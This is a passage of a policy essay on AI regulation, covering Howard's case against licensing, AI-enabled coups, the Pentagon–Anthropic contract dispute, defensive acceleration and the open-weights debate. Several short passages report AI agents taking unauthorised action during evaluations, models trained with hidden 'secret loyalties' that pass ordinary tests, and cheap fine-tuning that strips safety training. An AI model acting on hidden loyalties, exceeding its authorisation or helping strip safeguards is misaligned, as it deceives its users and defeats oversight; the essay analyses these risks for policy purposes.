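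Howard considers two possible futures. In one, AI turns out to be useful but limited. Licences would then be unnecessary, and at worst a few companies would dominate a valuable market. In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat.
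2. A rule that models must be safe therefore forces developers to keep the weights private and offer the public only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with access to the full model gain a lasting advantage. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one.
4. Everyone else who wants wealth or power now needs the full model too. Some will steal it through bribery or blackmail. Some will train their own, which cost about $100 million in 2023. Others will seek senior jobs in the companies and government departments that control access.
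5. Power becomes concentrated, and the weights spread anyway.

The last step is less contradictory than it sounds, because Howard is dividing people by whether they have the full model, however they got it. Large companies, governments and organised crime have it, while members of the public who obeyed the rules do not.

Two further premises support his preference for regulating how people use AI instead of how developers train it. One is that a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. The other is that "We have time", so legislators can learn more before they act.

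### How the steps look in 2026

The first step is still correct, since outsiders keep finding ways around developers' safeguards even as those safeguards improve. But the white paper did not require models to be harmless, and a developer could publish the weights of a model that added little risk. The second step therefore applies only to models that add a serious danger.

Howard's prediction fits those models well. Anthropic filters the public Fable 5, keeps Mythos 5 for selected partners, and has limited how much Fable 5 can be used to develop frontier AI, the use a competitor would value most. However, no licensing law required these restrictions; Anthropic chose them, partly out of caution and perhaps partly out of commercial interest.

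The usual reply to the third step is that money concentrates frontier AI even without regulation. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Howard himself describes several of the economic causes, noting that Google has more data than anyone else, collects more whenever people use its products, and designs its own chips. Abolishing every AI rule would not put a start-up on equal terms with Google. The relevant question is how much a particular rule adds to the advantage large companies already have.

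The advantage also probably won't last, since the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost less than $4 million three years later, even if computing became no cheaper. But a lead of a few months would matter much more if, as Howard expected, developers could use their best models to speed up their own research, because they would then improve faster each year and be harder to catch.

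The fourth step has had mixed results. Rising costs have made it harder to become a frontier developer. Howard thought limits on training compute would be impossible to enforce, because gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards. Start-ups have since trained models using computers on different continents, but only fairly small ones. He also argued that effective control would require surveillance of personal computers. That may be true of a permanent ban on dangerous models, as MIRI's researchers recognise, but a government can monitor the largest training runs without such surveillance. Theft remains a danger, so the EU's AI Act requires developers to protect their models' weights.

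Much of the spread of AI so far has come from developers who chose to publish their models' weights, which Howard would welcome.

Howard's premise that there was time to wait has aged badly. He relied on a forecast by Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at below 1%. But a model can be dangerous long before it reaches that level. Less than three years after Howard wrote, Anthropic was restricting a model because it was so good at hacking. He was right, though, that regulators would learn something by waiting, such as that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. This is a better argument for rules that officials can revise than for having no rules.

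### Licensing, monoculture and capture

Howard's strongest objection is to licences, which would require newcomers to get permission before building anything as good as the leading models. An unelected board would give that permission, and he thinks this board might become the most powerful group in the world.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argued against licensing in 2023. They named five risks, which Howard lists, of a system in which only a handful of companies could build state-of-the-art AI:

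- A monoculture may be less secure, since one flaw could affect everybody who depends on the same model.
- Outcomes may become uniform. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it misjudges will be turned down everywhere.
- A few companies would define the boundaries of acceptable speech.
- The same companies could influence people's attitudes and opinions.
- The industry might capture its regulator, so that officials served the companies instead of the public.

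The argument against monoculture is stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse. If there are ten suppliers, a fault in one model leaves the other nine working. But a criminal refused by nine models needs only the tenth to comply, so with more variety, what criminals can do may depend on the model with the weakest safeguards.

The evidence on capture is also mixed. Some developers' staff helped to write the white paper, yet in 2026 technology leaders reportedly objected even to a voluntary review. But Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, so large developers do not all see licensing as a way to keep out competitors. Developers could still gain influence over a regulator after a law had passed, particularly if the regulator's officials understood less about AI than they did. Howard proposes building expertise in government to prevent this. Governments can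 build some of that expertise by testing models, which does not require the power to refuse a licence.

Supporters of frontier rules reply that thresholds exempt small developers. California's duty to publish a safety framework, for instance, wouldn't affect a university laboratory that adapts an open-weight model. This answers the complaint that regulation would crush hobbyists and small firms, but it doesn't help a company trying to overtake the leaders, which has to cross the compute threshold to do so. Such a company can afford to write a safety report, but a year's wait for permission, or a refusal it cannot appeal, might end its attempt. Disclosure rules therefore add little to the concentration of power, while discretionary licences could add a lot.

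### Power that grows inside a developer

Howard's claim that an unused model is harmless is true if "use" includes everything a developer does with a model on its own premises, but regulating use would then mean regulating what happens inside the laboratory. The claim is false if "use" covers only products that customers buy, because a developer can run a model for months before releasing it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has reported AI agents taking unauthorised action even during evaluations.

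The claim is also hard to reconcile with the third step of his argument. If people with the full model have so much power over everyone else, an unreleased model is a danger that rules about applications won't cover.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the most extreme version of that danger, in which a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. They focus on future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely plotters, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

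They describe three mechanisms:

- Loyalty to a leader. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. Some of those people may refuse. An AI workforce that obeyed only the leader would remove that obstacle.
- Secret loyalties. Someone could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. If a government then installed the model in important systems, it would be relying on a tool that somebody else controlled.
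- Exclusive access. A few senior people might be the only ones able to use the most powerful systems for planning, persuasion or hacking. This could happen because one project is far ahead of the others, or because a few insiders control the leading project.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument is about what AI could make possible. But each mechanism can develop inside an organisation that nobody else is watching, so a lack of monitoring can also concentrate power.

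Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their frontier systems with several other parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Counting chips would help little with most of this. It could reveal that one project had far more compute than its rivals, but not whom its models obeyed. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would probably need the weights and the training records, because a model with one could behave normally in every ordinary test. Somebody would also have to log what insiders do with the models. Such logs can have gaps, as Anthropic's did on the platforms where contract workers tested its models.

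Closer government oversight also carries a risk, since heads of state are on the list of likely plotters. An agency that reported only to the president could give him the exclusive access described under the third mechanism. Sharing frontier systems among several parties is meant to prevent this. Howard's remedy also widens access, but to everyone instead of a limited number of institutions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

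Howard feared that groups with the full model could become more powerful than any state. So far the American government has been the stronger party, as when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A separate dispute earlier that year was over whether a developer could refuse to let the government use its model in certain ways.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the use of Anthropic's Claude models by the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had used the models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited it from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the department used the government version of Claude,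 so it observed the military far less closely than it did an ordinary customer.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His point about surveillance is plausible, because American law gives weak protection to records that businesses hold. Officials may be able to gather a great deal of this data lawfully, but until now they have lacked the staff to read it all.

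On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

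The designation allows the government to exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The department issued two designations under separate laws, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

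| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2011 law on military suppliers | A broader 2018 law on federal purchasing |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the department punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court cancelled this designation and the wider ban on contractors | The department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |
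| Latest known status | An appeal was still open in October | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found strong evidence that security was a pretext. Officials wrote the factual case for the designation one business day after Hegseth ordered it. The day after they completed it, the official who had called Anthropic a security threat emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

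The majority of the Washington court read the 2018 law differently, holding that a supplier could be a risk without any bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the department could not keep using an old version forever. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing their work. Judge Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and nothing in the record suggested that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

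The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, but not a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be designated a threat. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October petition for a rehearing argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

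Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the department expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

The department has a good argument that a private company able to veto military operations would hold a great deal of power without having been elected, and Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the government. But the department could have protected its authority by buying from another supplier, as Judge Lin said it was free to do. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic went much further, and would have warned every other developer not to refuse the department.

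The fear that a developer might train hidden behaviour into a new version is reasonable, and such behaviour would closely resemble the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. But the fear applies to every supplier, so independent audits of all of them would address it better than excluding the one that had openly stated its terms. The dispute also shows that buying from several suppliers, which protects a government from depending on one company, does not protect citizens if every supplier accepts the same terms.

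### Who is watched, who watches, and who may use the strongest models

People who argue about whether monitoring concentrates power are often arguing about different things, such as how much discretion officials have and who may use the best models. A rule can place duties on only a few large developers and still give one official too much discretion. An honest, independent regulator can oversee a system in which only the army and three companies may use the best models. Several institutional designs can limit power, but their effects differ across these questions.

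| Design | Who is watched | Who watches | Who may use the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | A company can challenge a demand for information | Judges can overturn an action that officials took for an improper reason | Judges can review an exclusion but may defer on military matters |
| Several overseers | Limited effect | No single official can act alone | Several suppliers and users prevent exclusive access |
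| Published rules | Thresholds show who is covered | The rules limit what officials may ask for | Open criteria show whether officials are favouring their allies |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal a hidden project | Officials can report abuse by their own agency | Staff can report secret loyalties or misuse by insiders |

Published rules do the most to establish who is monitored. A developer can check the compute and revenue thresholds in California's law to see whether its duties apply, but outsiders cannot tell which models the secret federal framework of 2026 covers.

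Dividing monitoring powers among different officials works only if someone enforces the division, and in the Anthropic dispute no one did until a court intervened. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence before it could designate a supplier under the 2011 law. The assessment came instead from Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this violated the regulations. It also found that officials had not briefed Congress as the law required.

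Courts can act quickly, as when Judge Lin suspended the government's orders 17 days after Anthropic sued. But the court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its final ruling took more than six months. Courts also act only when someone brings a case. Anthropic could afford to sue and knew what the government had done to it, but people whose data the military analysed with a more compliant supplier's model might never find out.

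Safeguards are weakest on the third question. The majority in Washington wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks, so firm limits on the military's domestic use of AI would probably require an act of Congress. Congress could ban particular uses regardless of what a supplier's contract said, and require logs that an independent inspector could read. The decision would then rest with Congress rather than with Anthropic or Hegseth.

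Officials could leave a use out of those logs, so an inspector would also need insiders who were willing to talk. California protects employees of AI developers who report dangers, but a state law can do little for a soldier or an intelligence analyst. Whistleblower protections also help only if a project has enough staff that someone might object. If AI systems take over most of the work, as in the first mechanism that Davidson and colleagues describe, fewer people will be able to refuse an order or report it.

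## Proposals to equip society to defend itself

Courts and legislatures can restrain the people who control powerful models, but they cannot restore a hospital's records after criminals attack it with a model they downloaded. The hospital needs protection of its own. Distributed self-defence consists largely of such practical work, for example:

- Software repair. Programmers look for flaws with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Google has added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software, which made them better at finding security problems, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute.
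- Disease. Laboratories test sewage for viruses, which can reveal an outbreak before many people see a doctor. Filters and ventilation in schools and offices slow the spread of airborne viruses, including ones that nobody has identified.
- Information. A camera can sign a photograph digitally, and editing software can record each later change, so a newspaper can check where the picture came from. The signature does not show whether the caption is true, and many genuine photographs have none.
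- Infrastructure. Hospitals install backup generators, and cities can practise restarting the power grid, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues suggest in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024).

A generator works equally well after a storm or a cyberattack, so nobody has to predict who the attacker will be or whether AI will be involved.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of this strategy d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that technology should advance quickly, because he thinks delay is very harmful and that whoever cheats on a halt will get ahead. But he wants engineers and funders to favour technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. He also wants protection that does not require giving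 more power to a central authority.

He insists on decentralisation for two reasons. First, he thinks free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects either continual conflict or a ruler who takes power by offering protection and never gives it up. Second, a central authority may itself cause the disaster. His examples come from Covid: the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne, and government-funded research may have started the pandemic, though this is unproven. He cites Bostrom's "freedom tag" as an extreme case of the centralised safety he wants to avoid.

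Buterin illustrates the alternative with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. People carry air testers, which receive a software update to detect the new virus. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. Filters have already made indoor air much safer. The outbreak ends within two months because about 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home when infected.

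The story depends on the fact that an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number started at three, filters that prevented half of infections would reduce it to 1.5, and masks and isolation that prevented 40% of the rest would reduce it to 0.9. One case would then lead to fewer than one new case in the tenth round of infection, instead of about 59,000. These measures can miss many infections and still end the epidemic, whereas Bostrom's police could miss no more than one attack in 800,000.

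It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Fuzzers are similarly ambiguous, since attackers can also use them to find flaws.

### Liability and a temporary cut in compute

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that defensive technologies might take decades to build, while AI as capable as people could be three years away and superintelligence another three. Buterin doesn't know whether they are right, but he considered what regulation he would support if they were. He is wary of rules based on the cost of training, which quickly become outdated. He is also wary of safety laws in general, because governments exempt their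 armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

His first choice is liability, which lets victims sue for the damage. He would start with users, because they decide how to use an AI system. If they had to pay for disasters, they would prefer tools that follow their instructions closely to agents that act on their own. Many users could not pay, so he would extend liability to the companies that develop AI systems or offer them as a service. More unusually, he suggests that the owners of any equipment an AI system hijacks should also be liable, which would give power companies and laboratories a strong reason to improve their security.

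That rule would be harsh on a small clinic with no security staff. Liability is also weakest as a deterrent against the catastrophes that most worry Buterin, because a lawsuit cannot recover more than the defendant owns.

If liability were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. The mechanism would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a secure component into every AI chip made for industrial use, but not into consumer devices.
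2. Each week, three major international bodies publish digital signatures. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. Each chip checks the signatures and runs for another week only if all three are valid.
4. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, the chips stop.

The bodies would use this power only after signs that AI close to superintelligence was about to do catastrophic damage. Buterin thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

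Buterin criticises central control, but he accepts this proposal because the controllers could not choose their targets. The same signatures would work on every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's data centre while keeping an ally's running, or exempt an army. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government could order one company to withdraw two models. The component would not report what a chip was computing, and it would do developers little harm until someone used it. He also expects the nuisance of connecting every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

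The scheme would still give each of the three bodies a veto over most of the world's AI, including systems that hospitals had come to rely on. A government that stole all three signing keys could keep its own chips running during a pause. Owners might also tamper with the component, as they might with the monitoring features Shavit proposed.

Existing chips would not have the component. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and no old chips were scrapped, chips made before the rule would still supply an eighth of the total after three years, and a 90% cut would not be possible until about four months after that. If superintelligence were five years away, governments would have to start almost immediately.

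Buterin calls liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Society would have to use the delay to strengthen its defences against hacking, plagues and manipulation, the ways he thinks AI could take over.

### Adapting to AI that has already spread

Bernardi and colleagues reach similar conclusions without Buterin's political philosophy. They distinguish controlling which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from reducing the damage those capabilities do once they have spread. They call the second approach adaptation, and compare it to preparing for a warmer climate as well as cutting emissions.

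Proponents of equipping society to defend itself expect control to become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to more developers, and smaller ones, every year, and perhaps eventually to individuals.

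Adaptation can interrupt the path to harm at three points. The table applies their scheme to two of their examples.

| Type of measure | Aim | A criminal uses AI-written emails to steal a company's secrets | Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff contact details private | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers |
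| Defend | Stop the attempt from succeeding | Train staff, warn them of suspicious emails and limit who can open sensitive files | Repair software flaws and share warnings |
| Remedy | Limit the consequences | Plant false documents among the real ones | Provide backup power, practise restarting the grid and compensate victims |

Someone has to notice a risk before society can adapt to it. Bernardi and colleagues define "resilience" as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses worked. They recommend that governments gather information through compute reports, model tests and incident reports, all forms of protective oversight. They also want developers to release models in stages, which would give everyone else time to prepare.

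Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical of controlling the models themselves. Someone planning a fraud can ask a model for a persuasive email without revealing its purpose, and the request can look the same as one for a marketing campaign. They conclude that the main defences have to be in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. Their argument is convincing for tasks with many innocent uses, but less so for requests that are dangerous almost whoever makes them.

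Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. Three should help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions such as the free press; building expertise in government and research; and taking direct precautions such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes open models, competition between developers and several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that policies in this fourth group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course if AI developed differently than they expect. But a government that changed its mind about open models could stop only future releases.

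In their 2026 essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation to work on these problems. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change.

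If organisations adopt AI slowly, there is reason for calm about many of its economic effects, but not about attacks. A hospital may need months to approve and install a new security system, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and therefore want governments to invest in defence early.

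### Who would pay

Nielsen criticises defensive acceleration partly because it does not explain how to make safety profitable. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that companies protect people well when customers can see the danger and face it themselves. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after three of the planes crashed, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Companies do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on other people, as it did with leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

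Many of the defences in this section mainly benefit people who do not pay for them. Clean air in a school also protects the pupils' grandparents, and a fix to free software protects every company that uses it. Economists call such things public goods and expect markets to supply too few of them. Nielsen says the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit.

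Governments are the obvious source of money for these defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and more bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). They suggest that the US government has done little because such work needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting an AI company, by contrast, may take only an order from the executive, and the company bears most of the cost.

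Another option is to tax AI companies for the danger their products create. In theory, the tax would equal the harm done to everyone else, as a carbon tax is supposed to. But Nielsen notes that official US estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide were roughly $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and over $200 under President Biden. The danger from an AI model is even harder to measure, and the tax would make harmless users pay for what criminals do. Nielsen still thinks the idea is worth developing as a partial solution.

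Buterin has worked on ways to fund public goods without leaving the choice to a central planner. Under quadratic funding, members of the public donate to projects, and a central fund tops up the donations. A project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives only $100. (In practice the fund is limited, so it scales its contributions down.) The formula rewards broad support over large donations, but Buterin concedes that it tends to become a popularity contest, in which little-known software that thousands of other programs rely on may get nothing. In his newer method, "deep funding", jurors compare how much pairs of projects contributed to a result, and AI models extend those judgements to projects the jurors did not consider.

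These methods suit small software projects better than school ventilation, which costs far more and has to be installed in every building. Public money is the most realistic way to fund ventilation, as well as security for hospitals that could not pay damages even if a law made them liable.

### Rules on use instead of development

Governments could also regulate how people use AI instead of regulating its developers. Howard points out that the law usually punishes the person who misuses a general-purpose tool, not its maker. Anyone may build a computer without guaranteeing that nobody will misuse it.

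His proposals are more specific than simply punishing offenders. He supports special rules for high-risk applications such as medicine. He would require organisations to disclose when they connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and in some cases to have it audited first. He would also secure the equipment an attacker needs. If a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, securing every one would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

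Rules on use work well for a hospital or a bank, which has a known address and a reputation to protect, but badly against an anonymous criminal abroad or an attacker willing to die. Securing laboratories and their equipment does not depend on the attacker fearing punishment, so against the worst attacks it is the more useful part of Howard's plan. But it requires governments to know who has dangerous equipment, which is a modest form of monitoring.

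### The dispute over open weights

People who agree about air filters and generators often disagree about open-weight models. Howard supports them because he thinks most people will use AI to create and protect. He argues that if everyone could study the best models, far more specialists in computer security and biological weapons would be looking for dangers and remedies than any one company could employ. He cites open-source software as a precedent, because most websites now run on programs that anyone may inspect and improve.

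He also cites research on "elite panic", the tendency of people in authority to assume that the public will behave badly in a disaster. The research supports his trust in ordinary people, but the argument for restriction concerns a very small number of unusual people. Nielsen raises a different doubt about broad participation. He could in principle rewrite his open-source web browser, but few people have the skill or time to do such things.

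Both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report* credit open models with benefits. The 2025 edition found that greater openness generally helps both innovation and outside scrutiny of safety, especially when developers also publish their training data and code. But it noted that people can use flaws they find in an open model to attack closed ones.

Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting downloadable AI models may make AI harder to oversee. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), he cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. For most other countries, a downloadable model is one of the few ways to adapt AI to local needs without sending data abroad. If rich countries restrict these models without offering an alternative, he expects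 more people to use AI through informal channels or providers outside Western regulation.

His evidence for this comes mostly from related problems. He cites chip smuggling and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting weights would increase the total danger. Some would-be attackers might settle for a weaker model or give up.

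Gomes also wants openness to be regulated. He would have chips keep a signed record of large training runs, allow the most capable models to run only on approved machines, and limit what a chip could do if it missed a regular compliance check. An international body comparable to the nuclear inspectorate would oversee the system. His defence of open weights therefore depends on some of the most ambitious monitoring yet proposed. Gomes notes that removing a model's safeguards takes negligible compute and that small models run on consumer hardware, so a record of large training runs would miss both.

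The main reply to Howard is that publishing a model also arms attackers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200. Nielsen describes an exercise in which participants asked the original Llama 2 model and an altered version for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The original usually refused, but the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. Nielsen cautions that they could have found this information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly, so the exercise does not show how much danger the model added.

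Closed models have a similar weakness. Gomes cites a team that broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's retraining service using ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can change or close that service. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it, and an attacker will keep the old one.

In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. The models have become much more capable since then. Nielsen thinks a ban would gain some time, but not much, because the knowledge of how to build such models spreads quickly and the cost of building them keeps falling.

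It makes more sense to judge each release by how much danger it adds, the standard the 2023 white paper proposed. If a model has a dangerous new ability, even a few months' delay is valuable if defenders use the time, and a developer that waits can still publish later. This is less than Howard wants, but it avoids an irreversible decision before anyone has tested the model.

### Slow defences, uneven protection and irreversible disasters

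Even well-funded defences may come too late. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and AI is changing much faster. Staged releases can give society some time to prepare, and Buterin's pause could too. Many defences, such as air filters and offline backups, already exist, so governments could start installing them before they agree about how dangerous AI will become.

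Protection is likely to reach the best-prepared organisations first. Kapoor and Narayanan consider programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places most at risk. Some defences spread easily because the people they protect do not have to do anything. For example, an email provider can improve its filter for all its customers at once. But generators and ventilation have to be installed one building at a time. A country that cannot afford to detect an outbreak also puts its neighbours at risk.

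Distributed defence is weakest where one successful attack would be enough to cause catastrophe. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. He suspects that people will one day discover some, that AI will hasten this, and that no defence will work against the worst of them. If he is right, the only safe option is never to acquire such knowledge. He considers defensive acceleration a good start, but his main concern is that it does not explain how to avoid acquiring this knowledge.

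Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each point. This is a good answer as long as these remain hard to acquire.

A city can restart its power grid after an attack, but no remedy would help after an attack that killed nearly everyone, so society would have to prevent it or stop it from succeeding. Several measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend for this, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, involve monitoring what people buy.

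## When wider access helps defenders more than attackers

A bank and a thief can use the same AI model to look for weaknesses in the bank's software. Whether society is safer when both have it depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to carry out attacks compared with defending against them. Military scholars developed the concept to explain why armies could seize territory more easily in some periods than in others. In 2026, AI models that were very good at finding software flaws gave the concept a practical test.

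### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Analysts often express the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) object that this treats the ratio as fixed, when it can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border costs about twice as much as a wall along half of it, but is far more than twice as effective, because an army can go round the half-length wall.

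Their software example works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. Both search at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The number of usable flaws the attacker can expect to find is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, since nobody can find more flaws than exist. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws.

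| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the defender makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 19 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, the defender misses so few that further effort on both sides favors the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A better search tool has the same effect as more effort, so if everyone gets one, security may get worse before it gets better. Using the same tool may partly offset this, because both sides may find the same flaws, which leaves the attacker with fewer that the defender has missed.

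Some contests never reach the stage that favours defenders. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target. If ten missiles come, about five get through, and if a hundred come, about fifty do. To do better by numbers alone, the ship would have to fill every possible path with interceptors, and they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe, though far from certain, think defensive drones might manage this against a swarm of attacking drones, because drones can hover and coordinate.

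### Four conditions that decide who gains

Defenders gain most when a repair is permanent. In the software model, a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it, and nobody adds new ones. Real programmers introduce flaws whenever they write code, so defenders gain an advantage only if they remove flaws faster than programmers add them. A router that its maker no longer updates will keep its flaws for as long as someone uses it.

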